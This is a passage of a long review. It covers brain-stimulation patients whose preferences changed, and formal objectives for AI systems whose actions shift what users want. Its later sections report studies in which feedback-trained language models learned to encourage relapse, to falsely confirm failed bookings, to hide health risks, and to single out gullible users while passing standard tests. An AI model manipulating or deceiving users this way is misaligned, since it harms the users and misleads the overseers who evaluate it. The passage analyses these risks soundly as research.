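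When Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published the case in 2012, they pointed out that patients don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker. The comparison is weak because a cardiologist can measure whether a heart is beating properly, while the patient knows best how happy he is. But he may still be a poor judge of the setting that makes him happy. A program that tuned the stimulator by his ratings would have chosen 4 volts, even though the ratings recorded only how each voltage felt at first, not what a month of it would do to his sleep, work or friendships.

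He had asked for less than that. Synofzik and his colleagues objected mainly that the costs were high and nobody had shown a benefit, not that making someone happier by stimulation was inherently wrong. Their objection is a good argument against leaving him at 4 volts indefinitely, but a weaker one against a small increase for two weeks with a check-up at the end, which would have produced some of the missing evidence.

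When patients control their own brain stimulation, their wishes can be a very poor guide to what is good for them. In a case from 1986, which Nautilus also recounts, a woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a device for adjusting the stimulation herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button at close to full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, repeatedly gave herself an irregular heartbeat and developed an open sore on the finger she used. If her welfare were judged by her revealed preferences, the device would count as serving her extremely well. She sought help only when her family pressed her to.

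Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist in Amsterdam, treated a young woman with OCD whose compulsions did not improve with stimulation. At one setting, however, she suddenly felt happy, and she asked Denys to leave it there because she finally felt well. Denys switched it off, telling her that a doctor's job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy.

The ethicist Maartje Schermer thinks this reason is too simple, since medicine already counts quality of life among its aims. Schermer instead questions whether the woman was better off. Someone's life may not be going well if compulsions still keep her from working or seeing friends, even if she feels happy. Schermer accepts that the stimulation would have improved the woman's wellbeing if she knew that the current caused her mood and that her compulsions remained, and still judged her life as a whole to be better with it. Even so, a doctor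 isn't obliged to grant a competent patient's request, and Schermer concludes that stopping the stimulation seems justified in general.

Later interviews with Denys's patients make the decision look harder to defend. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) reports that all 18 people interviewed preferred to have the stimulation, although seven of them did not count as responders by the usual standard, a 35 per cent fall in the symptom score. Some people whose scores had hardly changed described their lives as far more liveable, even as the difference between being suicidal or not. Others had better scores and still suffered considerably. A symptom scale can therefore miss what a patient values, and a happiness rating can similarly miss the harms that come with feeling happier.

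A patient's early wish to keep the stimulation on is also hard to interpret. *Identity challenges and ‘burden of normality’ after DBS for severe OCD* describes a man who, three days after surgery, begged his doctor not to switch the stimulator off because he had never felt better. His father remembered him as "very hyper" in this period. Nine months later he had no rituals left. At the time, his request would not have distinguished him from the woman whose compulsions remained, which is another reason to wait before deciding how much weight to give such a request.

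### The man who took to Johnny Cash

Stimulation can also give a patient new tastes. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man who had lived with OCD for 46 years before he received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens at about 60. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild. Around that time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and stopped listening to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and the Dutch songs he had played for decades. When his stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash without realising it and played his old favourites.

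The patient's old taste in music returned whenever the current stopped, which is stronger evidence that the current caused the change than most single cases offer, though it depends on what he and the people around him noticed at home. The current may have worked indirectly, by changing his personality in a way that made Johnny Cash's music appeal to him. After the operation he felt much more confident and called himself "Mr. B. II", and he felt like the hero of a film while Cash played. Mantione and colleagues considered whether he had acquired a new compulsion, but rejected this because he enjoyed listening and felt no distress when someone prevented him.

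A music player that followed his present preference would play Cash while the current was on and the Stones when it was off, and probably no one would be worse off. The fact that a current caused a preference is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to ignore it. Objections arise when the new wish has serious drawbacks or when other people have to live with it, as they did in this man's case.

He also took part in the interviews by de Haan and colleagues, who call him Adrian. He estimated he had lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions, though other stimulator settings brought them straight back. At work, where he had accepted every unpleasant task for fear of dismissal, he suddenly refused one and felt no fear. He believed he was becoming the man he would have been without OCD, partly because he recognised some of his father's habits in himself. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but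 felt that this was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and failed to notice when he annoyed people. With friends, he talked at length about brain stimulation and asked little about their lives.

Adrian's wife may well have been a more reliable observer than he was of how strangers and friends reacted to him. But she was no better placed to say who he really was, since his OCD began when he was 13 and she may never have known him without it. Clinicians who consult a relative need to separate what the relative has observed from the relative's opinion about who the patient really is. The hypomanic patients' families were useful because they reported behaviour that the patients had missed, and this did not depend on their having any opinion about the patients' true selves.

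### Feeling more like oneself

Adrian's view of himself was typical of the 18 people de Haan and colleagues interviewed, 6 to 91 months after their operations. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. Lea said that her compulsions had always been at the front, with her behind them, and that now she was at the front. Peter insisted that his life had changed and he had not, yet he was surprised to hear himself accepting invitations.

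The researchers chose participants for the variety of their experiences, and therapists recommended some because they expressed themselves well, so 13 in 18 is not an estimate for patients in general. The interviews are more informative about how people judge changes in themselves. Nine participants compared themselves with how they were before their illness, which is difficult for anyone who fell ill as a child. Some relied on relatives or friends who had known them then. One woman judged by whether she felt good about the new behaviour, so for her, asking whether a change was really hers was much the same as asking whether she liked it.

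Other patients differed on whether they liked the changes and whether they regarded them as their own. Janet had lost friends because she now spoke her mind. She could no longer concentrate on a magazine, felt less creative and cared less about other people, which she regretted. Still, she thought that this was probably who she was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. A device that asked Janet only whether she liked the changes might reverse some she regarded as her own.

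The participant who felt less herself, by contrast, had such a sharp rise in sexual desire that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her and having it. After her therapist altered the stimulation settings, she said, "now it's me again". She still had a short temper that she considered alien, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that she had not had it before. Her case is encouraging in one respect, because she could still recognise some of the stimulation's effects as foreign.

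*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a more recent interview study, goes further, calling the term "personality changes" misleading. Patients and their carers agreed that the patients felt more themselves and were better able to act on their own wishes. That may be true of most people who recover from OCD, but it doesn't fit what happened to Adrian's marriage or to the woman with the short temper.

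People with Parkinson's disease have given less positive accounts. Schüpbach and colleagues' *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006) reports on 29 patients assessed before surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. Their movement, daily activities and quality of life had improved, but their social adjustment had not. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation went back to work. Several patients struggled with how they saw themselves and their bodies, and later ethical literature often cites one patient's remark about feeling like an electric doll. A companion paper by Yves Agid and the same group, *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (2006), asks in its subtitle whether the doctor is happy and the patient less so.

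The contrast with OCD may come from what patients want. People with OCD hope treatment will change how they think and feel, so a change in either may be welcome, whereas people with Parkinson's disease usually have the operation to move better. But Schüpbach's study had no comparison group of couples facing Parkinson's without surgery, some of whom would surely have quarrelled too. The study does show that scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire can improve while a marriage or career gets worse. A device tuned to raise those scores would be counted as successful even in such cases.

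### How much of this the current causes

These few cases have had a great deal of influence. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that claims about changed personality and identity had multiplied far faster than studies of patients. Ethicists were mostly discussing the same few people. Exaggeration could harm patients, since those who fear becoming someone else may refuse a treatment that would help them.

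Frederic Gilbert, the review's lead author, does not dismiss patients' reports. For *I Miss Being Me*, an earlier paper with Goddard and colleagues, he interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease about how stimulation affected their sense of self. But it is hard to tell from such reports what caused the changes patients describe, because much else changes around the time of the operation.

Parkinson's disease itself may explain some of these changes. It goes on damaging the brain after surgery and can affect mood and motivation as well as movement, so a patient who is more withdrawn after two years might have become so without the implant. Medication is another possible cause. Doctors often reduce a patient's dopamine drugs once stimulation works, in one reported case by 80 per cent, and both the drugs and their withdrawal can affect behaviour. One of the nine patients with elevated mood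 became disinhibited and unfeeling two days after surgery, before anyone had switched on his stimulator. He had a history of compulsively taking dopamine medication, and his clinicians suspected the drugs, perhaps combined with the effect of inserting the electrodes.

Hope can also make people feel better. De Haan and colleagues describe a depression trial in which, after 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients had responded to real stimulation and 2 of 14 to sham stimulation. A later trial did find a difference between the two, so stimulation may still help with depression. But when a patient improves after years of failed treatments, with a team of specialists watching, the improvement alone doesn't show that the current caused it.

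Another possibility is that patients are struggling to adjust to being well. Clinicians call this the "burden of normality", a term first used for people who had successful epilepsy surgery. Someone who has organised life around an illness for twenty years loses the excuses, the help and the routine along with the symptoms. One woman interviewed by de Haan and colleagues now had time to meet friends but found that she had none. Partners may have to give up the role of carer, and some may find it hard to live with a spouse who was timid when they married and has become assertive. Any effective treatment could have these effects, but stimulation often works faster than psychotherapy, which gives patients and their partners less time to adjust.

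The explanations can all be true at once, and they call for different remedies. If the current directly makes a man short-tempered, his doctor should try other settings. If he is short-tempered because he no longer fears his boss, a setting that removes the temper may bring back the fear. If he and his partner are quarrelling over his new independence, they might be better off with counselling.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that claims about personality should match the evidence, but doubt that the trials Gilbert's team wants could show whether stimulation changes personality directly. A hypothetical study that switched the current on and off without telling patients which it was would detect a mood that rises in 15 minutes. It would be much less useful for a trait that develops over a year as a patient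 finds work, drops old friends and gets used to being listened to, because switching the current off for a week would not undo those changes.

There is therefore good evidence that current can change some patients' mood within minutes, since the change has come and gone with the voltage. It is reasonable to think that current also occasionally changes a particular taste or desire, as with the liking for Cash or the woman's libido. Nobody has reliable figures on how often lasting personality changes occur or how much of them is due to the current. Designers can't wait for those figures, because even a rare change of mood matters if the device takes instructions from the person whose mood has changed.

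### When the stimulation stops

Patients respond differently when deep brain stimulation is turned off, although doctors often reassure them that it is reversible. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* reports on a man with OCD who became anxious when his battery began to lose charge, and switched the stimulator off to save power. He relapsed completely within 24 hours and recovered when he switched the stimulator on again.

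*Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* describes another man, who was in a blinded trial. His symptom score fell from 22 to 3 after three months of stimulation. At a routine check six months after the stimulation began, his psychiatrist discovered that the battery had been flat for a long time, but the man was still free of symptoms. Unlike the first man, he didn't know that his stimulator was off, so expectation may account for some of the difference between them. He may also have changed in a way that no longer depended on the stimulation, or recovered for some other reason.

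Switching off the device is therefore an unreliable way to find out what a patient would have been like without it. It may bring back an illness, or it may leave a recovered person as they are. When Adrian's battery ran down, his playlist went back to the 1960s, but his years of saying no to people were not undone.

Several patients interviewed by de Haan and colleagues worried that their device might fail or that they might be unable to recharge it. One could not move abroad to be near his son because he needed the hospital to adjust his settings and replace his batteries. All of them had chosen the treatment as a last resort, and it had made them dependent in a new way, in addition to any relief it gave them.

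In 2023 Gilbert and two other colleagues described a woman with epilepsy who had lost her device. Her implant monitored her brain activity without stimulating it and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take precautions. She came to feel that she and the device had become one. Then the company that made it failed, and she had to have it removed although she wanted to keep it. A system can evidently become part of how someone sees herself by supplying information alone, as a memory aid does. Unlike most patients' requests in this literature, her wish to keep the device was also formed without a current lifting her mood. What she wanted was clear, but someone would have had to keep maintaining the implant after its maker ran out of money.

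## Eight ways to define alignment with a user whose preferences change

The doctors who treated the manic Parkinson's patient could switch off his stimulator and ask him what he wanted. In doing so, they decided which of his states should count, but only for one patient on one occasion. The designer of a device that adjusts itself has to make that decision in advance, as a rule that software can follow. Carroll and colleagues defined eight such rules and worked out what a system would do if it followed each one perfectly. Each rule either permits influence that users might well resent or risks keeping the system from doing much at all.

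### A decision problem in which the ratings change

Engineers commonly describe a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible situations, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next situation after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. For a writing assistant, the situation might be the text so far, an action might be a suggestion, and the score might be 1 whenever the writer accepts the suggestion.

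An ordinary Markov decision process has a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the user's *cognitive state*, written θ, which is everything in a person that affects how they rate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one state to another. The rating that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t is r(θ, t), even if the person is in a different state at that step. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk, though he may disagree with all of those views once he is drunk.

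The broad definition groups moods and beliefs with preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather separate them where possible, but existing methods of learning what people want can't reliably do so. The definition also suits embedded systems, since a brain stimulator may alter a patient's mood and a memory aid may alter its user's beliefs.

A designer could instead treat the user's cognitive state as part of the situation and use an ordinary Markov decision process, but would still have to decide whose rating to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has decided, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary one. Their model is useful because it makes that decision explicit.

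### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he is his usual self at the next step. The usual Bob rates the videos −100 and being left alone +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist rates the videos +100 and being left alone −100. (The ratings for being left alone come from another example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. If the usual Bob rated it 0, the videos would still win over three steps.)

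Never showing Bob the videos is the best policy according to his usual ratings, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but always showing them is best according to the ratings he would give as a conspiracy theorist. This is *normative ambiguity*, where no single policy is best according to the user's ratings in every state they could end up in.

A *preference shift* is a change in what someone wants or values, and an *induced shift* is one that the system caused. Identifying an induced shift requires knowing what would have happened without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction baseline*, which is how the user's cognitive state would have developed had the system done nothing. A policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the states they pass through, compared with this baseline. By this definition, a system can also influence people by preventing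 changes that would otherwise have happened.

An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every optimal policy under it influences the user. The system doesn't have to plan or intend the influence, which can be a side effect of achieving a high score.

Three objectives show how much the result depends on whose ratings the system adds up. Real-time reward uses the rating Bob gives each step when it happens. Initial reward rates every step as Bob would have at the start, and final reward rates every step as he would at the end. Each cell below gives the total for showing videos at every step, then the total for never showing any.

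| Horizon | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 against 10 | −100 against 10 | 100 against 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 against 20 | −200 against 20 | 200 against 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 against 30 | −300 against 30 | 300 against 30 |

Under real-time reward, a system that converts Bob loses 100 at the first step, recovers it at the second, and comes out ahead at the third. Under final reward, it loses nothing by converting him, because the converted Bob approves in retrospect, so it comes out ahead after a single step.

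Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out as his usual self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his ratings, the same objective leads it to show him videos indefinitely. If he then happened to stop believing the theories, the system would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for new ratings every few months wouldn't necessarily help, since he would give the same ratings each time while he was still a conspiracy theorist.

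### The poet who dislikes writing poetry

Optimizing for initial reward can also change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

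An assistant that follows Derek's initial ratings encourages him to write until he becomes a poet. He then rates his life at −10 for every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial ratings favor writing. Optimizing initial reward can therefore give a system a reason to change its user, even though the user's later ratings don't affect its score. Here, the assistant can satisfy Derek's original ambition only by making him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct similar examples in which the person's later ratings are arbitrarily low.

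Real-time reward handles Derek's case well, because the best policy is to leave him alone. Final reward produces the strangest behaviour. The best policy is to encourage him until just before the end and then stop, so that he goes back to being ambitious and not writing, and approves of all the years he disliked at the time.

### The eight objectives applied to one tenant

The following example uses invented numbers to compare all eight objectives on the tenant with the broken boiler. She starts out meek and is going to write three letters. Writing the first letter without help would make her firm, and she would stay firm. The assistant can suggest apologetic phrases, suggest firm ones, show an apologetic and a firm version side by side, or suggest nothing. Apologetic phrases make her meek for the next letter, while the other options all leave her firm.

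| Rating for one letter | Apologetic | Firm | Side by side | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meek tenant | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm tenant | −4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the formulas, θ(t) is the user's actual state at step t, θ(0) is the state at the start, and θ(H) is the state after the last step. Σ means a sum over all the steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Suggestions for the three letters |
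|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θ(t), t) | Apologetic, apologetic, apologetic |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ(H), t) | Apologetic, apologetic, apologetic |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ(0), t) | Apologetic, apologetic, apologetic |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ of the average of r(θ, t) over the states the user might have been in at step t under inaction | Apologetic, firm, firm |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θ(t), t), using only policies under which the user's states develop as they would under inaction | Side by side, firm, firm |
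| Myopic reward | r(θ(t), t) for the current step alone | Apologetic, apologetic, apologetic |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), where θ* is a state the designer has chosen | Firm, firm, firm, if θ* is the firm tenant |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No single sum: Σ r(θ, t) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | Side by side, side by side, side by side |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. The tenant gives a total reward of 9 if the assistant keeps her meek, but at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 if it lets her become firm after the first letter. So the assistant keeps her meek, because she is easier to please that way. Recommender systems trained over many steps come close to this objective, since they add up clicks that people make in whatever state they are in.

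Real-time reward can even select something that the user rejects in every state. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence moves them to a second state, where the ratings are 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone in both states, and leaving them alone for three steps gives a total reward of 15. But influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, only because they rate everything higher in the second state.

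The argument for final reward is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But the AI's influence may have shaped that hindsight, as it did for Bob. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, if we think of a reply as able to sway its reader word by word. Raters compare whole replies after reading them, when flattery or a convenient omission has already had its effect.

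An AI that optimises the initial reward, meaning the user's preferences at the start, keeps the tenant apologising even though she would have stopped wanting to after one letter. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user rates highly while he still believes in his unhealthy habits of thought. It would keep encouraging those habits even if he had been about to question them.

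Natural-shift reward addresses this by using the ratings the tenant would have given without the assistant. She would have become firm, so the assistant suggests firm phrases for the second letter. But the apologetic phrases in the first letter have kept her meek, and she rates the second letter −4. The assistant also pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have stayed ambitious without it.

Constrained real-time reward requires that the tenant become firm when she would have anyway. Within that limit, the system satisfies the preferences she has at each moment. The result looks sensible here, but the constraint also rules out changes that people would be glad of, so it suits a therapy chatbot or a teaching program poorly. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies this objective is to do nothing.

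A myopic system considers only the present step, so it won't sacrifice anything now to make its user easier to please later. It has no incentive to convert Bob, because the first video loses 100 immediately. But it still favors apologetic phrases for the meek tenant, because they please her now, and they keep her meek as a side effect.

Under privileged reward, the designer picks one of the user's states and uses its ratings throughout. The informed preferences on Gabriel's list fit this definition, as does AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective is sound if the chosen state is the right one. But someone has to defend that choice, and a system that serves the chosen state may still move the user out of it. For example, a designer who chose the ambitious Derek would also end up with the unhappy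 poet.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among the user's possible preferences. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if the user would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state they could reach. Among such policies, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other would be rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another. The philosopher Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges, that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

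Showing the tenant both versions every time scores 3 with both the meek tenant and the firm one. Unless the assistant chooses at random, any sequence that includes purely apologetic or purely firm suggestions is rated worse than no help by either the meek tenant or the firm one.

This objective does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In every state Taylor could reach, remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. The definition doesn't determine which one, so the assistant could choose by coin toss.

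The objective's main fault is that it often permits only inaction, as in Bob's case. The tenant's assistant can help her only because she likes one of the options in both states. Without that option, the assistant would have to stay silent. When no action passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

The objective also lets ratings from a reachable state rule out an action, even if nobody would want to bring that state about. Suppose months of slanted suggestions could turn the tenant into someone who hates being offered a choice. Because that state is reachable, the ratings she would give in it could stop the assistant from showing her two versions, even if the assistant never slanted anything. A designer could leave such states out, but would then be deciding which states count, a decision the objective was meant to avoid.

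### Why neither short nor long horizons remove the incentive

A designer could try to avoid these problems by adjusting how far ahead the system plans, but long horizons are risky under real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a simple kind of case, with a finite number of situations and no chance events, in which the user has two possible states and can't return to the original one after the system has influenced them. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after influence than any policy can earn without influence, then every best policy influences the user when the horizon is long enough.

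The reason is that the loss from influence is fixed while the benefit keeps accumulating. Suppose an assistant that changes the tenant loses 20 points on the first letter, because she finds its suggestions irritating, and gains 1 point on every later letter. An assistant that plans 20 letters ahead would lose a point overall by changing her, so it leaves her alone. One that plans 30 ahead would gain 9, so it changes her. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the arithmetic in his case is much the same.

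A system with a longer planning horizon can also influence people in ways that a short horizon rules out. For example, a program that plans one step ahead can't discover a way of changing someone that takes ten steps.

A system with a short horizon misses the later costs of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people distrust the recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to account for the cost of clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn how to addict its users.

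Whether influence outscores inaction may not follow a simple pattern as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third, with the amount falling by one at each later step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction earns 5. Influence leads by 10 to 6 over six steps and by 19 to 15 over fifteen, but falls behind again over sixteen, by 15 to 16. A designer who tested this system with horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem with either, and might choose 10 as a compromise, even though influence earns more than inaction at that horizon.

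It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the length of a session depends on what the system recommends later. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving as if it planned over the whole period its predictions cover. A writing assistant that picked each phrase by predicting whether the writer would renew her subscription would effectively plan months ahead.

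### What trained models have learned to do

The arguments so far concern ideal systems that find the best policy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users to see whether real training produces such behaviour. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with users played by another language model, which also supplied the ratings. The researchers then trained it towards its highest-rated conversations and away from its lowest-rated ones before the next round.

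Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a simulated user wanted to go back to drugs, the model learned to encourage it. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, because users gave error messages low ratings. On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views.

In most of these cases the model exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, rather than changing what they wanted. The case closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned not to mention the dangers, which made users far more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic for users in general, but argue that a few real people might respond this way and that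 a few would be enough.

A further experiment supports this. Only 2 per cent of the people talking to a therapy chatbot would reward it for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background information, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible, and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An embedded assistant that keeps months of its user's letters or conversations would have far more evidence of who is susceptible.

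The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

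The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the results confirm that short horizons do not prevent harmful behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about long horizons. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, which they attributed to unstable training. The experiments also involved no real users, so they can't show how often people would reward a system for behaving this way.

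*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the severe categories, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

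Sharma and colleagues found some uses of chatbots that resemble what a writing assistant does. People repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged. A few later returned and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that someone had actually acted against their values in this way. The researchers treat this rate as a minimum because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

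In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got more approval than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the reasons are unclear, and people who submit ratings may differ from those who don't. In a test on invented prompts, a model Anthropic trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

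A thumbs-up records what a person thinks at the time, as in real-time or myopic reward, and leaves out any later regret. The study shows that such ratings would sometimes reward this behavior, which Williams and colleagues had to assume, but it doesn't show that training on ratings made Claude behave this way. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the approval may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. If so, a system that refused to write the messages would override what its users want.

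### The same numbers for good and bad influence

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is exercising, she has more energy, rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings and the way her state changes are exactly the same as Bob's.

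Carroll and colleagues conclude that no rule based only on this structure can distinguish the two cases. A rule that implies the trainer should get Diana off the sofa also implies the recommender should convert Bob. Many people would want the first but not the second, though some would object to nudging Diana too.

One reply is that the description of Bob leaves something out, such as whether the videos are true, and that a richer model could include it. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could list everything relevant for a system that people use for many purposes. The reply still suggests looking at how the system changes people, since that is the most obvious difference between Bob and Diana.

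The model can barely represent this difference, because its reward functions rate what happens at each step but don't directly rate changes from one cognitive state to another. People often have *meta-preferences*, preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting not to want to smoke. The tenant might be glad to become more polite after reading a good book on persuasion, but object to picking up the same politeness from autocomplete. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, also had a meta-preference. In this model she can express it only indirectly, by giving those later requests a low rating in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing reward functions to rate changes of state as well.

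Another problem is that several of the objectives add up ratings from different states as if they were on one scale. The man in Tübingen rated his happiness at several stimulator settings, and no one can tell whether he used the scale the same way each time. People could also exaggerate. If the usual Bob knew that the system would add up his ratings, he could rate the videos −10,000 to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by rating them +20,000.

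*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions more generally whether preferences can adequately represent human values. Even if they can, a system would have to learn every relevant state of its user and how its actions move the user from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows this. In practice, they suggest learning it by pooling data from many people who pass through the same states. This is feasible for a chatbot with millions of users but not for an implant with a few dozen.

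### When there is no meaningful inaction

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This is hard to specify even for a recommender system, because it has to show something. Researchers studying whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have compared the algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they disagree about which comparison is right. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

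A writing assistant is an easier case, because its makers can switch it off for some users and see how their preferences develop. For a person who depends on a device, switching it off is itself an intervention. Without his speech prosthesis, the man with ALS would develop the wishes of someone who can barely take part in a conversation. Constrained real-time reward would require the prosthesis to keep his preferences developing in that way, which is absurd, since he was given the device so that he could live differently.

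Unambiguous desirability has the reverse problem. It is cautious when inaction is tolerable, but it permits almost anything when inaction is terrible. Suppose the man rates life without the prosthesis at −100 in every state he could reach. He now rates a faithful decoder at 50 and a decoder that quietly makes his sentences more agreeable at only 20. Over the years, however, the second decoder would turn him into someone who rates it at 60 and the faithful one at 40. In both states, he rates either decoder far above life without the prosthesis. Neither decoder is better than the other in both states, so both are also Pareto efficient. The objective would therefore allow a company to install either one, even though it was supposed to be the safest objective.

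People can also come to depend on ordinary software. At the most severe level of reliance that Sharma and colleagues looked for, users feel they can't get through the day without the chatbot. Taking it away would show how they cope with losing it, and they might never return to how they were before they started using it.

A designer could compare a device with its most restrained working version instead of with no device. For the prosthesis, that might be a decoder whose language model only corrects obvious errors and never improves the user's phrasing. The agreeable decoder would then fail, because it scores 20 by the man's current preferences, while the restrained one might score nearly 50. But even the restrained decoder favours common sentences over unusual ones, and any effect this has on him over the years would not count as influence under this comparison.

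## When a changed preference still counts as the user's own

From ratings alone, we can't distinguish Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories from Diana's conversion to exercise. Philosophers have mainly looked for the difference in whether the new preference is still the person's own. Much of this work concerns patients with brain stimulators, who sometimes say they have become a different person.

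Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Numerical identity* is being the same individual at two different times. *Narrative identity* is who that individual is, according to the story that makes sense of their life. A thief who becomes a priest may have changed his narrative identity completely, but he is numerically the same man, so he still owes money to the jeweller he stole from.

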